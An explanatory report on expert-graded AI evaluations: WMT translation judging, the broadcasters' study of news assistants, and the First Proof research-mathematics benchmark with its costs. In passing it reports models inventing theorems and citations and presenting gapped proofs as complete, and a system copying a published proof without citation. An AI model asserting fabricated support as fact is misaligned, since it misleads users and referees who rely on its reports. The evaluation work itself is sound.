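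The six strongest participants were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and four entries that teams had built for the contest. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents but 74.7 on those with video or screenshots.

Positions in the middle of the table depended heavily on whether scores were averaged over items or over documents. Annotators scored each spoken document as a single item, whereas a software document could contain up to 37 items. In the material that Kanojia and colleagues had translated, speech made up 20% of the items but 66% of the documents. Their entry came thirteenth of 44 when they averaged over items and twentieth when they averaged over documents. The same change moved machine translations that people had corrected from eighth to second.

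That entry also provided a test of automatic metrics. The team had collected candidate translations from seven families of models and used metrics to choose the best one for each document. Human judges scored the chosen translations about level with the strongest systems when they came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini. Translations chosen from a smaller open model scored 14 to 17 points lower than those systems on the same passages. One metric, MetricX, had rated the open model TranslateGemma above both frontier models.

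An AI judge did no better at assessing human translation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that its system placed from-scratch human translation in the middle of its ranking. The language pairs differed slightly, so the comparison is loose, but a laboratory relying on this judge would have got a very different impression of how models compare with translators.

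### Comparable years and corrected mistakes

WMT's scores are a poor guide to progress over time because the texts, languages, judges and method all change. A system that scored 85 in 2025 and 88 in 2026 may not have improved. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, point out that nobody yet knows how contrastive judging affects the results.

The archive is more useful for this purpose, because researchers can run a new system on an old test and compare it with earlier systems under the same rules. The Amsterdam team tried its voting method on the 2025 test before entering in 2026. As with Humanity's Last Exam, though, newer models may have trained on the published texts.

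Running the test every year has also given the organisers repeated chances to correct their mistakes. In August 2025 they published an automatic ranking and warned that it might favour systems tuned to the metrics (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). The human evaluation confirmed that it did, and the organisers decided not to publish an automatic ranking in 2026.

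The organisers also had a researcher with translation experience re-check the 2025 Serbian results. Toloka's annotators had failed to flag non-existent words, marked correct passages as wrong, and penalised some systems for using the Latin alphabet, with scores ranging from 10 to 90 for the same fault. The researcher re-annotated 40 documents, each in nine translations. Gemini stayed ahead of the human translation, but Claude 4 dropped to about the same level as a system that had originally scored 14 points lower. The re-annotation was one person's judgement and did not change the official table, but the organisers published both in the same paper.

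Some of the organisers work for companies with systems in the contest. Cohere employees judged the Italian translations in 2025, when a Cohere system came fifth. Cohere's Command A was also one of the automatic judges that year. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) discloses that Tom Kocmi, who leads the task, also led Cohere's 2026 entry. Outsiders can check for favouritism because WMT releases the individual judgements.

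## Public broadcasters check how AI assistants report the news

News answers are harder to check than the translations that WMT's judges compare with a fixed source text, because the facts may have changed since last week and an answer may distort the articles it cites. In May and June 2025, public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about current events to four AI assistants that can search the web: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. The BBC led the study, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service media, coordinated it. In the study's best-known result, the 271 journalists from these broadcasters who rated the answers found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

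### Thirty questions in 14 languages

For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the organisers started from what BBC audiences were searching for, added EBU data, and picked the 30 questions that the most broadcasters had published something about. They did not consider difficulty, which Humanity's Last Exam used to filter its questions, and nobody tried to trick the assistants. The list included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

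Twenty-two broadcasters took part. Finland's Yle took part in both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of 30 questions and 2,760 possible answers from the four assistants. The journalists rated 2,709 of them. They also rated 353 answers to questions of local interest that some broadcasters had added, such as whether surrogacy is legal in Czechia, but the main percentages exclude these.

The organisers used the free versions with default settings, because most people probably use those. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. Each question was asked in a new chat and opened with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", translated where necessary. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted those blocks for the test.

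The journalists rated each answer on five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations
- sourcing
- the separation of opinion from fact
- editorialisation, meaning value judgements that the assistant added and that readers might attribute to the broadcaster
- context, meaning enough background for a non-expert to understand the answer

For each criterion they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

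Professional knowledge helped with some of these judgements. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a lewd joke from one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes as if it were reporting. The Radio France journalist knew the programme was satire, while a grader that only compared the answer with its source might have noticed just a slight misquotation.

*AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025), by DW, a German broadcaster that took part, confirms that reviewers graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They may sometimes have guessed, since Copilot tended to be brief and Perplexity once listed 19 links under one answer. They also knew that every answer came from a machine. WMT mixes human translations in with the machine ones, but the broadcasters included no human answers, so nobody knows how often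 a journalist's short answer would fail the same test.

Staff at each broadcaster then checked that there was clear evidence for every significant issue. This check could remove an unfair verdict, but it would not have found errors that the first journalist had missed, except in sourcing. The organisers briefed all the journalists with the same examples, but did not publish a figure for how closely their ratings agreed.

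### What the 45% counts

The headline figure is the share of answers that fail on at least one of several criteria, so it combines very different failures. Copilot wrongly told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope, and gave the date of his death in the same answer. The organisers also counted any answer without a direct link as having a significant sourcing issue, so an assistant that correctly said Türkiye is not in the EU would also fail if it gave no link.

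Adding criteria cannot lower a composite failure rate. If answers fail each of five criteria 10% of the time, independently of one another, 41% will fail at least one. The EBU study's separate failure rates were 31% for sourcing, 20% for accuracy, 14% for context, and 6% each for editorialisation and for confusing opinion with fact. These add up to more than the 45% composite rate because many answers failed several criteria.

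By the journalists' ratings, only 20% of all answers had a significant accuracy issue, so more than half of the 45% that failed were not seriously inaccurate. The 20% includes misquotations. Without them, the journalists found significant factual errors in 464 of the 2,709 answers, or 17%.

The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), nevertheless said in its headline that this happened "45% of the time". Gizmodo's *AI Assistants Get News Wrong 45% of the Time, Study Finds* made a stronger claim. Of the answers that cited a broadcaster's content, 15% introduced a significant inaccuracy into it, which is a better figure for misrepresentation.

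The other failures can still mislead people. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. Both numbers were in the source, but scientists had studied only 29 of the events in detail. A reader would conclude that climate change played a part in 11% of events, but the researchers found that it had in 86% of those they could investigate.

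An answer fails the composite if it has one significant fault, whereas in HealthBench good advice can make up for bad. But the composite does not weight faults as NOHARM does, so an invented quotation counts the same as a missing link.

### Gemini, and differences between broadcasters

The table below, based on the published counts, shows the percentage of each assistant's answers that had a significant issue, by type of issue. "Facts" excludes misquotations, and the quotations column covers only answers that contained a quotation.

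| Assistant | Any criterion | Sourcing | Facts | Quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 20 | 11 | 10 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 23 |
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 14 | 20 | 13 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 16 | 11 | 10 |
| All four | 45 | 31 | 17 | 12 | 14 |

Gemini failed about twice as often as any other assistant, and nearly all of its extra failures were in sourcing. Only about 4% of its answers had a significant issue but no sourcing issue. Gemini had the lowest rate of significant factual errors, though its lead over Perplexity is within the margin of error.

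The headline figure would have been about 34% without Gemini. The figure also weights the four assistants equally, regardless of how many people use each one, so it doesn't measure how often a typical user would run into a problem.

Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a wrong or uncheckable claim about its sources, such as attributing information to a broadcaster but giving no link or linking to someone else's site. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. Counting missing links takes no judgement, so any bias among the journalists cannot explain that part of Gemini's result.

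The composite ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. Each had only about 120 answers to the shared questions, but chance alone would have put most of them between roughly 36% and 54%. Either the assistants' answers or how strictly the journalists rated them must therefore have differed for reasons other than chance.

Language was probably not the only cause. DW and the BBC both asked their questions in English, but DW found significant issues in 53% of answers and the BBC in 37%, including answers to the BBC's own extra questions. The organisers say they did not design the study to compare countries or languages, and they mention differences in rating as one possible cause. They did find that answers in English were more likely to include at least one link, which a computer can count. The press release's claim that assistants misrepresent news "regardless of language" is fair only in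 that every broadcaster found failures.

### The earlier BBC study

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024 and published the results the following February. It put 100 questions to the same four assistants, and BBC journalists who knew the subjects rated the answers and found significant issues in 51% of them (Tobitt, 2025, *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*).

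The later figure of 45% comes from 22 broadcasters, so it is not comparable with the BBC's earlier 51%. The organisers compare only the BBC's own results, in which the rate fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. That drop of 14 percentage points has a margin of error of about eight points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The assistants may have improved less than this suggests. Because the organisers were coordinating 22 broadcasters, they had to choose the questions further in advance. As a result, fewer questions were about stories still developing when the assistants were asked, and assistants are known to struggle with such stories. But the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which would tend to hide any improvement.

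ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds and its accuracy did not improve, so the second set of questions was probably not much easier to answer accurately. Gemini's rate of significant accuracy issues fell from 46% to 25% between rounds, which looks more like a change in the product than a result of easier questions. Its sourcing hardly changed. Both accuracy results are imprecise because the second round had only around 60 BBC answers per assistant.

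### Objections and replies

The test questions began by asking for a particular broadcaster's reporting, such as NPR's, which few people are likely to do. The organisers reply that they wanted to see how assistants treat broadcasters' content, that the assistants still used other sources, and that answers lost no marks for ignoring the broadcaster. But they suspect the request led Gemini to name broadcasters without linking to them. If they are right, the wording of the test caused some of the sourcing failures, which make up the largest part of the headline figure. Asking the same questions with and without the request would show how much difference it makes, and a program could at least count the links.

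The broadcasters also have a commercial and legal interest in the result. The EBU and its partners launched a campaign on 5 May 2025, less than three weeks before the first test questions. According to The Star's *AI developers should counter misinformation and protect fact-based news* (2025), the campaign calls on AI companies to use news only with the originator's permission and to make the original source "apparent and accessible". CBC/Radio-Canada, which had two services taking part, is suing OpenAI over copyright along with other Canadian media organisations. In DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the broadcaster's director general argues that publishers can't keep producing fact-checked journalism without proper attribution.

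This interest matters most for sourcing, because publishers benefit directly when assistants link to them. Blind grading and the second check on every significant issue help guard against bias in individual ratings, but the broadcasters still chose the criteria. They argue that users need links to verify what they read, which is true whoever profits from the links. They also published the counts for each criterion, so sceptics can exclude sourcing. Without it, 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" still had a significant issue, compared with 9% of those on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

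Lifting the blocks gave the assistants material they normally lack, so their everyday answers about these broadcasters' stories could be worse. In Radio-Canada's tests, 58% of the 108 sources ChatGPT cited came from Wikipedia, and the organisers think the publishers' lawsuit may be the reason.

The tests are also difficult to keep current because consumer products change quickly. By 16 October 2025, days before the results came out, the free version of ChatGPT had switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5, while the free version of Gemini still used 2.5 Flash. The organisers accept that updates may have improved the answers, but note that free versions had changed less than paid ones. They see the rapid changes as a reason to repeat such tests more often and find quicker ways to run them.

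The developers' published responses were general and neither addressed the October figures nor disputed the method. Reuters asked the companies for comment, but its story, carried by Deccan Herald as *AI assistants make widespread errors about the news, new research shows*, relies on earlier statements. Google had said that it welcomes feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft had acknowledged hallucinations as a problem. In February, OpenAI told the BBC that it helps ChatGPT's users find good content through summaries, quotations and links.

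### The toolkit and the campaign

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), published alongside the results, describes what a good answer needs (accuracy, context, a clear line between opinion and fact, and sourcing). It also lists 38 ways an answer can fail, 14 of them related to sourcing, with examples from the study. A developer may find this list more useful than the 45% figure, because an out-of-date article and an invented link need different fixes. Someone still has to decide whether a given answer has each fault, so the list isn't a ready-made benchmark.

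The EBU said its members were urging national and EU regulators to apply existing laws on digital services, media pluralism and information integrity. The BBC had already asked in February for a regulator or research institute to test the assistants regularly. The EBU also launched a campaign with publishers' associations, "Facts In: Facts Out", which asks AI companies to take responsibility for the news they pass on. In FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT*, the head of one partner association calls the campaign "an invitation to collaborate".

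The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. That would take a lot of work, since journalists reported that checking a single answer could take hours. Other teams have since run audits. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement, and can subtly lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories.

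Nobody seems to have repeated the broadcasters' study by July 2026, when the EBU spoke at a side event of a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU demanded enforceable accountability from AI companies. The article notes that 10% of people in a large survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier. It also supports the EBU's case with the 45% figure, which by then described products from more than a year before.

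## First Proof: mathematicians referee AI proofs

The mathematicians who run First Proof have kept their results more current than the broadcasters have, with three rounds of testing in 2026 alone, each on ten new problems. The problems come from mathematicians' own research, and an AI system has to write a full proof for each. Correct proofs of the same theorem can take quite different routes, so an answer key is little use for marking them, and someone who knows the field has to read each step.

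A computer can check a proof once someone has translated it and the theorem into a formal language such as Lean. But *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such work, stresses that a successful check does not show that the formal statement matches the intended problem or that the result adds anything to mathematics. First Proof asks for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and, since June, has had specialists referee them much as a journal would.

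### February: an open experiment

The founders were tired of relying on companies' own accounts. Daniel Spielman of Yale was one of the eleven mathematicians who set the first questions. He complained in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* that almost all papers about people using language models came from the firms that make them, and read like "a bit of an advertisement". Most other tests used contest problems. *First Proof* (2026), the founders' first paper, calls these an artificial domain, far from researchers' work.

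The founders chose ten questions that had come up in their own research, each with an unpublished proof of at most five pages. They posted the questions and the encrypted answers online and gave everyone a week to attempt them. Encryption kept the answers secret and prevented the founders from quietly changing them after seeing what the AI models produced.

The AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems, according to *Inquiry & Impact*, a publication of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. But nobody graded the entries formally. Mathematicians discussed them on a message board, where they found some nearly impossible to check and often could not tell how much a person had helped. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgement, and that its process was not as clean as a controlled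 evaluation would require. The February figure therefore reflects the combined work of the models and the people around them. The founders had warned from the start that their list was not yet a benchmark.

### Closing the loopholes

The organisers set up a nonprofit foundation and designed the second round to remove those doubts. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards, most of them aimed at a particular way of getting a misleading result.

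The organisers accepted only problems whose solutions had never appeared online or in any public forum, because a model might otherwise have been trained on the answer or be able to find it on the web. The authors' proofs could be up to eight pages long, and an independent expert checked each one.

The authors also needed to check whether their problems were too easy, but typing a problem into an ordinary chatbot could reveal it to a company whose model would later be tested. They therefore tried the problems on models under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider keeps no copy of the query. The organisers dropped two problems at this stage because their solutions followed quickly from existing literature. They did not try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was not available with zero data retention.

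None of the models in these trials solved any of the final ten problems, so the trials acted as a difficulty filter like the one used for Humanity's Last Exam. Wrong answer keys are less of a risk here because experts read both the human and the machine proofs. But the filter may have lowered the scores of the models used in it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was used in the trials, and the one June entry built on it passed one problem. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was not part of the filter, passed five. This comparison is only suggestive because the Gemini entry's software also malfunctioned during the test.

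Hindsight is another danger, because people readily decide a problem was easy once a machine has solved it. Before the test, each author wrote a statement about the novelty of the proof, its strategy and its difficulty. These statements show how poorly human effort predicted the machines' success. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four to five months on the research behind problem 6, but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. Larry Guth's problem 4 had taken about two weeks at a third of Guth's working time, yet no system made substantial progress on it.

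The organisers ran every system themselves to rule out human help. They started each one on a rented server, gave it a file with the ten problems and allowed it 24 hours without further contact. A harness could still make many attempts internally, but nobody outside could pick the best one. The organisers published the logs and source code, so others can look for signs of human guidance and check the costs.

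Finally, an author with a stake in an AI company might leak a problem or choose one that suited the company's model. Contributors promised not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026. They could still hope for a job afterward, but the ban covered the months when a leak would have affected the June results.

### Where minor revision ends

Thirty referees graded the June solutions, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Four systems had produced 39 solutions, and two or three referees read each one. The solutions carried random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and only the editors knew which system had written each one. The problem authors suggested the referees. Richard Schwartz, who set problem 2, evidently graded answers to it, since one reviewer of that problem was shocked that the papers cited did not include "mine".

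Referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A problem counted as solved if the solution was judged essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. When a proof contained a mistake or a gap, the organisers told referees to imagine that another mathematician with the right knowledge had repaired it. The revision was minor if they would trust the repair without checking it, and major if they would want to read it first.

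This is a practical test because it asks referees about something they do in their own work. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 clearly failed it because of a gap. The answer relied on a "fact" that was supposedly in the literature, but one of its citations proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a good deal of time on ways to prove it, but agreed that this would take substantial work. They debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the solution, either of which would have counted as a fail, and the editors rejected it.

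The organisers also ruled that a correct and comprehensible proof had to be graded minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations. This rule mattered for Problem 2, a variant of Schwartz's recent theorem on how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band. Schwartz set the variant for First Proof, and it needed a somewhat different argument. Three systems solved it by adapting the published proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of Schwartz's paper line by line, down to the labels in the diagrams, and never cited it. Abouzaid and colleagues say a journal would probably have rejected such a paper at once, but it passed under their rules.

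Before the test, Schwartz estimated that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. The systems did the easier task, solving the variant with knowledge of the earlier proof.

### What the June referees decided

At least one system passed seven of the ten problems. The editors' verdicts and the running costs were as follows:

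| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA Moonshot | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Random heat equation | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattices | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
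| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| **Passed** | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| **Running cost** | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil, a harness from a team mainly at ETH Zurich, used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its main model. It cost more than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own, but it passed problems 3 and 5, which that model had failed. The Moonshot harness, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), used the same model and passed the same five problems as the model on its own, at 41 times the cost. Momus, from Princeton, was the Gemini entry with the faulty software, and its cost is an estimate from its logs.

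ProofCouncil might have scored seven if server errors at OpenAI had not left it without an answer to problem 6. Both other systems based on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem, though ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's own solution came from a separate retry. The missing answer explains why Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best model "six or seven" of the ten, and probably also why First Proof later counted ProofCouncil's score of nine in October as two more than its score in June.

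Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The referees' reports are more informative than the scores because they describe how the proofs went wrong. The systems tended to work through routine steps in great detail and skim over the hard ones. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. The deduction was logically sound, but the paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement the model had to prove.

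### Four answers to problem 5

The systems differed most instructively on problem 5, set by Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti. It concerns an equation that can be pictured as describing the temperature along a thin rod. Heat spreads, random noise disturbs every point, the two ends stay at zero, and an extra push acts only where the temperature is exactly zero. The systems had to prove or disprove that the equation has at most one steady state, meaning a probability distribution over temperature profiles that doesn't change over time.

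There is at most one, but the push is too concentrated for the usual methods to work. The three mathematicians took four to five weeks to prove it. They said they had needed the right mix of people, since some knew how to prove uniqueness and others how to obtain the estimates.

ProofCouncil began with a lemma that limits how much the push can contribute over time. It could then treat the equation as a small disturbance of a simpler one without the push, whose steady state mathematicians already understand. Next, it showed that any set of profiles with zero probability in that steady state also has zero probability at later times in the original equation, wherever the rod starts. It derived uniqueness from this. All three referees called the solution, which cost $313, essentially flawless. The approach was new to them, and one intermediate result was stronger than its counterpart in the human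 proof.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also produced a purportedly complete proof, for $11. It correctly showed that a steady state exists, but its argument for uniqueness misquoted a known theorem, applying it to every starting profile when it holds only for almost every one. The theorem allows exceptions that have zero probability in the known steady state, and a second steady state could consist entirely of such exceptions. The proof therefore skipped the main difficulty of the problem. The organisers note that a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

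The UCLA system proved that a well-known distribution is a steady state, at a cost of $642. Its answer listed several conditions that would imply uniqueness, with a note that it had not shown any of them to hold. Momus's answer, which cost $61, also disclosed the gaps in its argument.

The referees unanimously rejected the answers from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA system, and the editors rejected the one from Momus. These verdicts were reasonable for proofs, but the June scale did not distinguish an admitted gap from a confident error, and a mathematician would much rather receive the former. ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied mainly on the same model. Since each made only one attempt, nobody can say how much of the difference between their results came from the harness and how much from luck.

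### October: three scores and a penalty

For the third round, the organisers raised the limit on the authors' proofs to 12 pages. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), so a correct proof that borrowed without credit could score high on correctness and low on attribution. The organisers also introduced negative marks to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one.

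Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a problem counted as solved at 0.5 or above. Suppose a system scores 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. If its chance of being right is *p*, submitting an answer earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

The expected score for submitting a proof is positive only if *p* is above one half. At *p* = 0.3, a system would lose 0.4 points on average by submitting, whereas in June submitting could not lose it any points.

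Thirty referees met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to grade the five systems' answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, list the scores:

| System | Main model | Web search | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 7 |
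| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | No | 0 |

The number of solved problems does not reflect the new penalty, because a blank and a wrong answer both count as unsolved. Siege submitted only five answers, three of them correct, so all-or-nothing marks would give it a total of +1. MerLean solved four, but its total would be −2 if its other six answers had each scored −1. A mathematician with no time to check every proof might well prefer Siege.

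The table also doesn't reliably show which company has the better model. Siege ran without web search and with its model at "high" effort, while GPT-6 Astra had web search and ran at its maximum setting. MerLean did worse than GPT-6 Astra even though it used that model, so an elaborate harness can evidently worsen a model's results.

First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. GPT-6 Astra's cost works out to about $5 for each problem it solved. ProofCouncil solved two more problems for an extra $1,852, or $926 each. The organisers worry that access to computing power could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics. However, both runs cost less than in June, when ProofCouncil cost $3,186, the OpenAI model cost $117, and both solved fewer problems.

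The separate scores revealed weaknesses that a count of solved problems would have missed. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and in seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers had a negative average score for exposition. Poor exposition makes a proof slower to check and its mistakes harder to find, even for an expert.

Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It spent about $2,000, and every answer it submitted contained major errors. The referees thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concluded that open-weight systems lag much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured across general benchmarks. That may well be right, but the evidence comes from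 one model in one harness, and the organisers did not test Kimi K3 on its own. They plan to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how those systems fail.

All ten October problems had at least one correct solution, compared with seven in June. The models had surely improved, but the increase does not show by how much, because the two rounds used different problems, page limits and marking schemes.

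### Later uses of the problems and reports

Some of the UCLA researchers who had entered the June round later built another system, Ansatz, and ran it on both sets of problems themselves. Jiang and colleagues report that Ansatz passed all ten June problems, nine with full solutions and one with a partial result. On the October set, it solved eight within the time limit and one more after the researchers removed the limit.

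These scores look better than any in the official rounds, but no referee graded the proofs. A model accepted them, and for the October problems another model compared the final statements with the published answers. The researchers warn that this is different from expert validation. In a variant where the system approved its own intermediate claims, a fresh model rechecked 206 of them and rejected 20. Those claims were not a random sample, so the 10% rejection rate is not a general error rate. Still, an error in an early claim can undermine every later claim that depends on it.

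Better automatic graders would make such home trials more useful, and the referees' published reports can be used to test those graders. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the June solutions and verdicts as a benchmark for proof-checking methods. On First Proof's advice, the researchers left out one system whose proofs were full of errors. Because the answers were now public, they also blocked the First Proof website and checked which pages the AI graders visited.

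Anyone who reuses the problems will need to take the same precaution. First Proof publishes everything, so each batch can provide a clean test only once, and the organisers must find ten new problems every few months.

### What ten short proofs leave out

A score out of ten has a wide margin of error. The page limits also exclude much of mathematics, since many important proofs run to dozens or hundreds of pages. Guth's problem was only the first of three new steps in an unpublished paper, and a system that can prove one step may not be able to plan all three.

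The June contributors worked mostly in the United States, for logistical reasons, although the organisers tried to balance fields and locations. The organisers also required every model to be publicly available, because they wanted to inform mathematicians about tools available to them. The results therefore do not cover the stronger models that laboratories have not released. Developers can also choose not to take part. Google entered neither graded round under its own name, although other teams used its Gemini models.

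First Proof's largest omission is that it does not test the ability to find good conjectures and definitions. Abouzaid and colleagues consider this at least as important as proving theorems, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing it. In every First Proof problem, a person has already decided what is worth asking, and the systems usually have the information that a short proof exists. A researcher starting on a new question has neither advantage.

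### Donations from the companies under test

First Proof asked for donations from companies whose systems it was considering for the test, and Anthropic and OpenAI both donated. The organisers call the donations unrestricted, meaning the donors did not earmark them. The foundation set its own limits on how it spent them. In June it used the money to create problems and assess solutions, including a modest research grant for each referee, and paid none of it to the editors or directors. In October it limited the donations to scientific and outreach activities. First Proof also received money from the US defence research agency DARPA, two philanthropic funds and Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

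These rules prevent the people who make the final decisions from being paid with company money. Referees do benefit from that money, but they don't know whose proof they are reading, and outsiders can compare their reports with the proofs. The organisers have also published results unfavourable to a donor. In October, Anthropic's entry solved three problems, fewer than either of two academic harnesses built mainly on a competitor's model.

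The remaining risk is in decisions that blind grading does not protect. The editors choose the problems and the systems, set the rules, and know which system wrote each solution when they settle the verdicts. They also need money for the next round, and a donor could stop giving after a bad result, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with donors even if nobody asks for a favour. First Proof publishes its expenses, which will help outsiders judge how much it depends on any one company.

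## What expert evaluation costs and whom it represents

First Proof's accounts can show where its donations went, but not the full cost of its tests, because the tests mostly use the working time of mathematicians whose universities pay their salaries. Other expert communities also rely on time that someone else pays for. The table compares the main tests from the six cases, including two for the physicians.

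| Project | Experts | Judged | Judges per item | Who paid or organised | Test, then publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2024 | 54 specialists, plus 308 online testers | 5,313 flagged answers | 1 in regional languages | IMDA, a government body | November–December 2024, then 2025 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Nearly 1,000 question writers | About 13,000 questions | 1–3 in the first round | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Autumn 2024, then January 2025 |
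| HealthBench | 262 physicians | 60,896 verdicts on single criteria | Usually 2 | OpenAI | Test dates not given, then May 2025 |
| NOHARM, first version | Physicians in ten specialties | 4,249 possible actions | 3 | Public agencies, foundations, Stanford | Test dates not given, then late 2025 |
| WMT, 2025 | Translators, linguists and paid bilinguals, total not given | About 18–21 systems in each of 16 language pairs | 1 or more | Different sponsors for each language | July 2025, then November 2025 |
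| Broadcasters' study | 271 journalists | 2,709 answers | 1, plus a check on significant issues | 22 broadcasters | May–June 2025, then October 2025 |
| First Proof, June | 30 mathematicians | 39 proofs | 2–3 | Grants and donations, some from AI companies | 28 May–1 June 2026, then 10 June |

In both June and October, First Proof published its results nine days after its last test run. The broadcasters took about four months, and by then the free version of ChatGPT ran on a different model. First Proof was quick because it brought its referees together for two days and had only 39 proofs to review.

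### The price of a referee's attention

Thirty referees working for two days make 60 person-days, or about 1.5 per solution. If a specialist's day is worth $1,000, which is an assumption rather than a published rate, refereeing cost about $1,500 per solution and $60,000 in total. Computing for the four systems cost about $9,100, of which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro accounted for $117, or about $12 a problem.

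The gap between the cost of grading an answer and the cost of generating it was wider in October. With five systems and ten problems, the referees had at most 50 solutions to grade, so each took at least 1.2 person-days on average, or about $1,200, while GPT-6 Astra's answers cost $3.60 apiece. Its predecessor's answers had cost more than three times as much in June, but mathematicians have not become faster at reading them since then. Elaborate harnesses are a partial exception, since UCLA's system cost $480 per problem to run in June, which is comparable with the cost of reading the result.

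These estimates don't count travel, the editors' work (which continued until 8 June), the months the authors spent on the problems, or the expert who checked each human proof. Abouzaid and colleagues also needed several rounds of invitations to find three referees for each problem, and they don't state the size of the research grant each referee received.

An organiser who had to pay market rates would compete with data companies such as Mercor, Scale AI and Toloka, which recruit specialists to write and grade material for AI developers. First Proof's referees spent about 12 hours per solution, assuming eight-hour days. Each solution would therefore cost roughly $600 to referee at $50 an hour and $2,500 at $200, so the cost depends heavily on what referees could earn elsewhere. First Proof also banned its problem authors from working for AI companies for seven months. A problem author who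 would otherwise have consulted one day a week at $1,000 a day would have lost about $30,000.

Humanity's Last Exam sent about 13,000 questions to its reviewers, more than its organisers could afford to give that much attention. If checking an answer properly took half a day, checking all of them once would have taken 6,500 days and cost $6.5 million at the same assumed rate, 13 times the prize fund. The organisers let reviewers skip most of this checking, which later led to disputes over the answer keys.

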